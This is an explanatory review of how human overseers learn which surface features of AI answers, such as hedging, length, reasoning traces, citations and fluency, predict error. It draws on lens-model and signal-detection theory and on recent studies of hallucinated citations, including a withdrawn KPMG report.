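# How Human Overseers Learn Which Surface Cues Predict AI Error

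## What does it mean to learn a cue to AI error?

A human overseer decides whether to accept, reject or check what an AI system produces. Few overseers can check everything, so they judge partly by features they can see at a glance, such as an answer's fluency and length, how much doubt it expresses, and whether it cites sources. Some of these features may predict error and others may not. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people learn uncertain signs like these, mostly with tasks unrelated to AI, and much of their vocabulary also applies to overseeing AI.

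In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies serve customers with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. To a partner at the firm who had one afternoon to approve it, the report would have looked like careful work. Its chapter on individual countries contains many case studies of real, named companies, backed by 45 endnotes, most of which give a title, a publisher and a year.

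GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five of the 45 endnotes in KPMG's report pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 garbled the title or some other part of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. Around half of the claims that rested on these endnotes appeared to be false or misattributed. GPTZero blames an AI research tool, but it has an interest in finding such errors because it sells software that detects them. Complaints from organisations described in the report support the finding that it contained false claims. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report.

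The partner would have struggled to find this out in an afternoon, because the endnotes had no web addresses and often named the wrong author, so tracing a single one took guesswork. 45 is also a modest number. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that one AI research assistant's reports had a median of about 78 in-text citations in one round of tests and 74 in another. Checking 78 citations at two minutes each would take more than two and a half hours. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use the term "temporal asymmetry" to mean that AI can produce in moments what an expert needs far longer to evaluate. They add that an answer's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, since a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

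Many people skip the check. In a survey from *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation errors in research papers, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but these reviewers had agreed to do the checking.

### Validity and use

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that a reader can see without checking the content. The presence of endnotes is a surface cue, but whether they support the text is not, because the reader has to check them. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his co-workers drew a similar distinction in 1975 between surface data, which the judge has, and depth conditions, which the judge must infer (quoted in Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*).

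Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the answer being right or wrong. Cue use is how strongly a person's judgements depend on the cue, whatever its validity. Learning a cue means matching its use to its validity, which can involve abandoning a favourite cue as well as adopting a new one.

The KPMG endnotes illustrate the gap between the two. Nine of the 45 put the source's title in quotation marks. By GPTZero's verdicts, four of those nine led to a real source, compared with one of the other 36. GPTZero suspects that a more accurate tool or a human editor produced those nine. The quotation marks were therefore a valid cue within that document, but it is unlikely that any reader used them. The presence of endnotes probably did sway readers, though it had very little validity.

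Researchers can measure cue use without knowing which answers were right. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI responses. They found that features such as length and formatting were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities people had been asked about. This is evidence about what people reward, but measuring cue validity also requires a record of which answers were correct.

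### A hundred answers

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, and someone then checks which answers are right. Some of the answers contain a hedge, which is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "might".

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Not hedged | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of all AI answers of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not they contain the cue. In this example it is 20%. Among hedged answers, 12 in 32 are wrong (37.5%), compared with 8 in 68 among the others (about 12%), so errors are roughly three times as common among hedged answers. The cue's validity, measured as the correlation between "hedged" and "wrong" (each scored 0 or 1), is 0.30.

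Now treat the hedge as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that set it off: 12 of 20, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that set it off: 20 of 80, or 0.25. Both terms come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, and they apply to people as well as to cues. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes scoring people who check AI-assisted work by the share of errors they correct (H) and the share of true statements they change (FA), and then combining the two:

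d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to call an answer wrong. Someone who rejected all the hedged answers in the table and no others would have a d′ of about 0.93 and a c of about 0.21.

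Studies of AI often report a cue's quality as its AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the probability that the cue ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. We can calculate it from the table by considering one wrong answer and one right answer, each drawn at random. With probability 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, only the wrong answer has a hedge, and the cue ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, only the right answer has a hedge, and the cue ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 0.45 of draws, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so a coin toss decides and is correct half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.45 + 0.45/2 = 0.675.

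The correlation between hedging and error depends on the error rate, but AUROC does not. Suppose a better system gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, with the same hit and false-alarm rates for hedges. The AUROC is still 0.675, so the cue ranks answers as well as before, but the correlation falls to about 0.11. The system now hedges on 12 wrong answers and 245 right ones, so nearly every alarm its overseer sees is false, and a hedged answer is wrong less than 5% of the time.

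A valid cue can also be a bad reason to reject an answer. In the original table, an overseer who rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest makes the right call 72 times, while one who accepts everything makes it 80 times. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold. With equal stakes, an overseer should reject on a cue only if it is more than 4 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, because the odds that an answer is right are 80 to 20. A hedge is only 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times as common. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold halves to 2 and rejecting hedged answers becomes the better policy. Even when hedging doesn't justify rejection, it can help an overseer choose which answers to check. An overseer with time to check 32 answers finds 12 errors by picking the hedged ones,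 and would expect to find about 6 by picking at random.

Over-reliance is accepting AI answers that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI answers that are right. The overseer who accepts everything over-relies 20 times, while the one who rejects every hedged answer over-relies 8 times and under-relies 20 times. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises this concern especially for high-reliability contexts. The tendency is easy to understand here, because accepting everything was the better of the two policies when the stakes were equal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who can see an AI's output and know that the AI is usually right but sometimes wrong.

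### The lens model

Real answers have many surface cues at once, and the cues overlap, since a long answer has room for more citations and hedges. The psychologist Egon Brunswik drew this situation in a diagram known as the lens model, although Kaufmann and colleagues point out that his colleague Fritz Heider had the idea first. The cues stand in a column, with the truth, which the judge cannot see directly, on the left and the judgement on the right. Lines fan out from the truth to the cues and come together again at the judgement, like light through a lens. The lines on the left stand for cue validity and those on the right for cue use.

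*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats AI oversight as a search for cues that something is wrong. One precondition it lists is that the overseer can notice the relevant cues. A badly designed interface or too little time can keep the overseer from noticing cues, and so from weighing them.

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues turned the picture into algebra, and the psychologist Ledyard Tucker simplified the result. The analyst fits two regressions on the same list of cues. One finds the weights that best predict the truth, and the other finds the weights that best predict the person's judgements. The lens model equation then breaks accuracy into parts:

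r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, go through the symbols one by one. For an overseer of AI they come to this:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the overseer's judgements and the truth.
- R_e is the predictability of the task: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth.
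- R_s is consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the overseer's own judgements. It is low for someone who trusts a certain kind of answer on Monday and distrusts the same kind on Friday.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the overseer's weights resemble the true ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the overseer picks up on something real that is missing from the analyst's list, or on a pattern that a weighted sum cannot express.

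Suppose that length and citations add nothing to hedging in the invented table, so that all the cues together reach the 0.3 that hedging reached alone. R_e is then 0.3. The overseer weights hedging in the right direction but also gives length about half as much weight, which is a mistake, though a mild one: if length is unrelated to hedging, G comes out at about 0.9. Say the overseer is fairly consistent, with R_s at 0.8, and knows nothing beyond the listed cues, so that C is 0. The second half of the equation vanishes and

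r_a = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

That is a weak result for somebody who is doing most things well. Perfect matching would raise it only to 0.24. Adding perfect consistency would raise it to 0.30, the limit for any amount of practice with the same cues. If the cues were twice as strong, the original overseer would reach 0.43 with the same faults. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reports average achievement of 0.55 across 259 judgement tasks, most of which had far better cues. Brunswik likewise granted that the judge is an imperfect machine, but he attributed error in general more to the undependability of the cues.

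An early study illustrates the cap. In 1954 Todd, a student of Hammond's, had ten clinicians estimate the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Dhami and Mumpower report that the four most valid cues predicted measured IQ with a multiple correlation of 0.479, and the clinicians' median achievement was 0.470, so they had almost nothing left to gain from those cues. With access to a record of what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64.

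Researchers can also use the equation to find out where a group of judges falls short. Hammond and his colleagues reanalyzed a study of clinicians with three levels of training. The original author had concluded that experience did not improve performance. Hammond's group found no difference in consistency between the three levels, but the better-trained clinicians had higher G, so their weights were closer to the true ones.

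The cap is strict only while C is zero. If the overseer in the example knows enough about the subject to notice a wrong date or an impossible drug dose, C might rise to 0.3. The second half of the equation then adds 0.3 × 0.954 × 0.6, or about 0.17, and achievement rises to about 0.39. This is more than anyone could reach from the surface cues alone, but the overseer reaches it by starting to check the content.

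### Three things an overseer could learn

Someone who works with the same AI system for a month might learn how often it is wrong overall, which topics it fails on, or which features of a single answer signal error. This report is about the third kind of learning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly separates the cues in earlier experiments into "category-based" cues, such as a description of the AI's accuracy in a given context, and "output-based" cues, such as an explanation or a disclaimer attached to the answer. The three kinds of learning are easy to confuse in practice because any of them can change how often a person accepts the AI's output.

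Knowing the error rate makes an overseer more cautious but no better at picking out the wrong answers. Someone who knows only that a fifth of the answers in the table are wrong, and so rejects a fifth of them at random, can expect to reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) has changed but sensitivity (d′) is still zero. So if people in an experiment accept fewer answers after a run of errors, that alone does not show that they learned a cue.

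Topics are harder to rule out. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions were about tax law and 50 were about European capitals. The AI got every capital right and hedged on two of them. On tax law it got 20 wrong and hedged on 30, of which 12 were wrong. Together, the two halves give exactly the table above. But within tax law, 40% of answers were wrong whether they were hedged (12 of 30) or not (8 of 20). An overseer who came to distrust hedges after seeing these answers would have learned only about the AI's trouble with tax law. To show that people have learned a cue in the answer itself, a researcher has to compare answers on the same topic or adjust for topic in the analysis.

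The laboratory version of this learning is multiple-cue probability learning. *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2012) defines it as a way to study how well people learn imperfect relationships between cues and outcomes. On each trial, participants predict an outcome from a set of cues, each of which predicts it with some probability, usually below 100%.

What the experimenter tells participants between judgements matters a good deal. Outcome feedback is the right answer, given after each judgement. For an overseer of AI it amounts to "that one was wrong", and it took about eight months to reach KPMG. Task information is how the cues actually relate to the outcome, for example that 37.5% of hedged answers are wrong and about 12% of the others. Cognitive feedback is information about how participants have been weighting the cues, for example that they reject long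 answers twice as often as short ones. These are Karelaia and Hogarth's definitions. Older papers often use "cognitive feedback" for a package that also includes task information, so a claim that cognitive feedback works may rest partly on participants having learned the true weights.

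## Which surface features of AI answers predict error?

Before anyone can give overseers task information, someone has to measure how the cues relate to error. That means collecting many AI answers, marking each right or wrong, and comparing the visible features of the two groups. Researchers did a good deal of this in 2025 and 2026, mostly to build automatic error detectors rather than to help human readers. They mostly studied hedging, length and citations, and paid very little attention to fluency.

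### Hedging

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested hedging directly in *Wrong with Confidence*. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (downloadable) models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each question came in a complete form and an incomplete one. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete form referred only to "this chief". The researchers did not ask the models to express doubt, so they counted only hedges that an ordinary user would see. They sorted the answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") and a middle category for plain statements and words such as "likely".

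The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. The AUROC was 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between hedging and error, well below the 0.30 in the earlier invented example of a hundred answers. The real hedges produced fewer false alarms than those in the example, but flagged less than half as large a share of the errors.

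In this study 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but that figure would not carry over to a more accurate system. About 44% of all answers in the study were wrong, partly because half the questions were incomplete. If the error rate were 20% and the models hedged on the same shares of wrong and right answers, only about 36% of hedged answers would be wrong. Hedging could also look like a better cue than it is if models both hedge more and make more errors on harder questions. But when Sadi and colleagues allowed for differences between questions, the odds of a hedge were still about 2.5 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

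The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and otherwise guessed what the question was about. These guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for answers to complete questions. Yet the models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their other wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. An overseer who ignored the answer and noticed only whether the question was incomplete would also have reached an AUROC of about 0.56, by the same calculation as before.

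The figures may well differ somewhat in other settings. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, and either choice may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge also varied by model, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The figures also depend on how the wording was coded. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

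A hedge can fail as a cue to error because its wording may not match the model's confidence, or because that confidence may not match the truth. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews the second problem and finds that models' confidence signals typically separate right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. Hedges that conveyed this confidence perfectly would separate them no better.

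Even that range is less useful than it sounds. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an error rate of 25% withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the remainder are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, this also discards 52% of its right answers, and at 0.85 about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. They also point out that a model could give every answer 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time, yet its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. A model that hedges on every answer gives no help in finding them either.

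Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied whether the wording of 13 models matched their confidence across 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". The averages predicted confidence on new questions from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

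The phrases also differed little from one another. For most models, their ranking was fairly consistent across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. An overseer probably gains more from noticing whether an answer hedges than from learning that "perhaps" is a worse sign than "I think". Liu and Cohan told their models to mark uncertainty, so hedges in everyday answers may be even less consistent.

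### Length of the answer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared elaborate methods of detecting hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, with measuring the length of the answer. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 factual questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Length alone reached an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.77 and 0.73. Another detector, Eigenscore, reached 0.75 for Llama but only 0.69 for Mistral, no better than length.

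The paper suggests that models add context to keep a false claim coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. The marking scheme may also account for part of the effect, because it counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals are usually longer than a name or a date, but overseers can recognize them without considering length.

The marking method can also make length seem linked to error when it isn't. Many earlier studies marked answers with ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently failed the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. Length will therefore look like a strong cue in any study that marks answers this way. The AUROCs above use GPT-4o mini's marks, which agreed with human judges much better than ROUGE did.

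Answers also vary in length for reasons with no obvious connection to error. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 medical questions with and without a line about who was asking. Answers averaged 188 words when the asker was anonymous and 259 to 268 words when the asker claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. Sadi and colleagues did not measure whether the longer answers were more or less accurate. An overseer who reads answers written for many different users would do better to compare lengths among similar requests.

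The evidence on answer length comes mainly from small models and questions that can be answered in a few words, so it does not show whether a ten-page report is more likely to be wrong than a five-page one.

### Length of the reasoning

Many newer models write out a draft of their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and some products let the user read it. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right answers, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped heavily, so the length of a single trace is only weak evidence that its answer is wrong. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found longer traces for wrong answers on all three datasets it compared.

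*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well output length separates right answers from wrong ones. Eight open-weight models, some with reasoning and some without, answered 1,171 problems eight times each. The AUROC of output length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths problems, far above that of hedges in answers, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Outputs vary much more in length on open-ended maths, which makes length a more useful cue. Multiple choice also limits every cue, because a lucky guess looks exactly like an answer the model knew. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one model's right answers on a hard science test were lucky guesses, and that no signal from the model's own output could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.735 on that test.

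Question difficulty alone could produce results like these, just as trouble with tax law did for hedges in the earlier example. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with short traces and gets 5 wrong, then answers 100 hard questions with long traces and gets 45 wrong. Even if length is unrelated to error within each set, 45 of the 50 wrong answers have long traces, compared with 55 of the 150 right ones, and predicting error from length gives an AUROC of about 0.77.

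Harder questions lead to longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* found this on maths problems graded by difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

To separate length from difficulty, researchers can compare several attempts at the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 maths questions and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy, leaving only differences between attempts at the same question. For most models, shorter attempts were still more often right. This link was most consistent on harder maths questions, while on easier ones some DeepSeek models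 occasionally did better with longer traces. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that in two small models, wrong responses averaged more than 5,500 tokens longer than right responses to the same problem. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that the link remains after adjusting for difficulty.

Length therefore indicates more than a question's difficulty, but overseers can rarely see this for themselves because they usually have only one answer to each question. The length of that answer reflects both how hard the question was and how badly the attempt went. Both raise the chance of error, so length is good enough for choosing which answers to check first. But shortness is a poor reason to trust an answer to a question that the overseer knows is hard.

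Length also predicts error less well when the task changes. When Althoubi moved from the maths benchmark used for fitting to four others, the AUROC of length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The link between length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of maths problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its third and fourth tenths and 44.4% in its longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and its longest tenth was not its least accurate.

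The wording of a reasoning trace can also signal error. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a higher density of tentative words, and of phrases such as "I think", in incorrect reasoning. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces. Raw counts need adjusting for length, because longer traces have more room for such phrases. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's output on a maths benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.807. With the effect of length removed, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly below chance, so the words' apparent predictive value had come from length.

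Other signs are more reliable. *Know When to Stop* compared traces of similar length and still found more recalculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues had a model map the steps of each trace and flag abandoned attempts. The share of steps in these attempts predicted error more consistently than length. When the researchers edited failed attempts out of incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially, so the attempts themselves seem to contribute to errors. To use this cue, an overseer has to follow the reasoning well enough to see which attempts failed. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a simpler measure, the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, on the grounds that trace length and stated confidence are inconsistent cues across models.

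### Citations

A citation raises three separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it is on the topic, and whether it supports the claim.

The share of cited sources that do not exist varies widely. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) puts the range across studies at 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how researchers asked for references. Systems that search the web do better. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since the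 Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with simpler search.

Some published papers also contain invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) notes that GPTZero found more than 100 of them in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This figure is not comparable with the percentages above because it is a count, not a rate, and because authors and reviewers had already had the chance to correct the papers.

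Some surface features help to identify invented references. *GhostCite* found that the invented share of model-generated references rose with the claimed year of publication, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Models have seen little recent work in training, so this cue should be much weaker for a system that can search for recent papers. Familiar author names help less, because Walters and Wilder often found real authors attached to fictitious titles. A dead link is ambiguous, because about 65% of those from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, while for four other OpenAI models every dead link appeared to be invented.

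Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked all three questions of the same citations. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, split the resulting reports into claims with their citations, and retrieved each source. Software tested whether the link opened. An AI judge then decided whether the source was on the topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. Five of the models show the pattern:

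| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 frontier models, the leading commercial ones, more than 80% of citations were on topic, yet the sources supported only 39% to 77% of claims.

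An overseer can learn very little from checking whether links open. Even if every dead link from Claude Opus 4.5 belonged to an unsupported claim, a working link would raise the chance that the cited page supports the claim only from 76.8% to about 78%. Only one of 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4's links failed, so this test could reveal almost nothing about which of its citations were good. Confirming that the page was on topic would raise the chance of support for GPT-5.4 from 47.7% to at most about 51%.

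When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. GPT-5.4's support fell to 45.9% at ten calls, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100 calls, and then dropped again. The researchers suggest that models misattribute facts or run them together when they have to combine many sources. A report that looks more thoroughly researched may therefore be less well supported.

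The method may somewhat understate support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have covered all of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these figures don't measure how often answers are false.

A long list of citations is not a good sign either. Onweller and colleagues found lower support among the providers whose models cited most. In the ten-system comparison by Rao and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent cited the most addresses, about 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones (13.3%). Both studies compare different systems, so they do not show that a given system's answers are worse when they have more citations.

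Question difficulty can make citations a misleading cue, just as it can with length. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts and let each model decide when to search. An AI judge scored factual accuracy on a five-point scale. All four models scored lower on the prompts where they searched (3.13 to 3.81) than on those where they did not (3.85 to 4.42), but they mostly searched on harder questions. When the researchers disabled search on those prompts, three of the four scored even lower (GPT-5.3 dropped from 3.50 to 2.81), and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better. An overseer who only compared answers where the models chose to search with answers where they did not could easily conclude that searching causes errors.

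### Fluency and confident tone

There is little direct evidence on whether fluency predicts error. A proper test would rate answers from current models for both fluency and correctness. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) comes close, because it labels AI-generated scientific text separately for fluency and factual accuracy. Automatic detectors were not consistently better at finding false statements when tested only on fluent text. Clumsy writing was therefore probably not their main problem, but the result does not show whether clumsy text is wrong more often.

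Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words, is a rough proxy for how smoothly an answer reads. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.78 for Llama and 0.64 for Mistral. But it rose with answer length for Llama (a correlation of 0.84) and fell with length for Mistral (−0.42), so it was hardly measuring the same thing in both models. Readers also cannot see perplexity, and improbable words can still read smoothly.

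Fluency can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it varies from answer to answer. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays from four recent models with 150 essays by human experts and non-experts. The AI essays had a more uniform spread of rhetorical devices. They also had about twice the density of "performed hesitancy", Bakhshi's term for wording that sounds doubtful but doesn't tie the doubt to evidence, though the prompts had asked the models to engage with uncertainty. Bakhshi did not measure error, and rhetoric is not the same as fluency. Still, if current models' prose is this uniform, its fluency is probably little help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

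Confident tone hardly varied either. Sadi and colleagues classed only 2.1% of wrong answers as assertive. Even if no right answers had been assertive, assertive tone alone would have predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.51. Most answers, right or wrong, were plain statements. These figures don't measure how much readers trust that plain style.

### The measured cues

The strengths below come from different tasks and models, so they do not amount to a ranking.

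| Cue | Direction | Strength | Setting | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in the answer | More error | AUROC 0.56; wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% without a hedge | Short factual questions, five open-weight models (Sadi and colleagues) | Question difficulty, partly adjusted for |
| Longer answer | More error | AUROC 0.64 to 0.73 | Factual questions, two small models (*The Illusion of Progress*) | Difficulty; refusals marked as errors |
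| Longer output, open-ended maths | More error | AUROC 0.757 to 0.965 | Eight open-weight models (Althoubi) | Difficulty |
| Longer output, multiple choice | More error | AUROC 0.521 to 0.798 | The same eight models (Althoubi) | Difficulty; lucky guesses |
| More hedges in the output | More error | AUROC 0.807, or 0.474 with length removed | Maths, Qwen3-8B (Althoubi) | Length |
| Changes of strategy in the trace | More error | 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces | Reasoning models (*Know When to Stop*) | Length and difficulty |
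| Recent year on a reference | More invented references | 27.61% invented for 2000, 98.75% for 2025 | References generated by models (*GhostCite*) | Whether the system can search |
| Working link | Slightly more support | From 76.8% to about 78% at best | Research reports, Claude Opus 4.5 (Onweller and colleagues) | Nearly all links work |
| More citations | Less support | No AUROC available | Comparisons between systems (Onweller and colleagues; Rao and colleagues) | Other differences between systems |
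| Use of web search | Lower accuracy | 3.13 to 3.81 out of 5, against 3.85 to 4.42 | The same 1,000 prompts, four models (Amani and colleagues) | Difficulty; search itself usually helped |
| Assertive tone | Unclear | Present in only 2.1% of wrong answers | Short factual questions (Sadi and colleagues) | Almost no variation |
| Fluency | Unknown | No direct measurement | Indirect evidence only | Probably little variation |

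## Which features do people go by before any training?

People who start overseeing an AI system already have ideas about what a trustworthy answer looks like. Researchers study these ideas by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, and measuring whether people trust it more. If the change leads people to accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it has mainly made them more willing to accept answers (a shift in criterion, c) rather than better at telling right from wrong (a gain in sensitivity, d′).

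### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of change in a single experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024 they gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The researchers took the material from ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and all the sources were real and on topic.

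| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed.

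Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. Kim and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two effects, so explanations seem mainly to have made people more trusting. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Answers that came with only an explanation averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

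Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. But some of this benefit came from people reading the sources, which means they were checking the content rather than responding to a surface cue. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not and 19.5% when there were no sources. By these figures, the cases where participants opened a source account for slightly more than half of the improvement. That split is rough because participants chose when to open sources, and the more careful ones may have done so more often.

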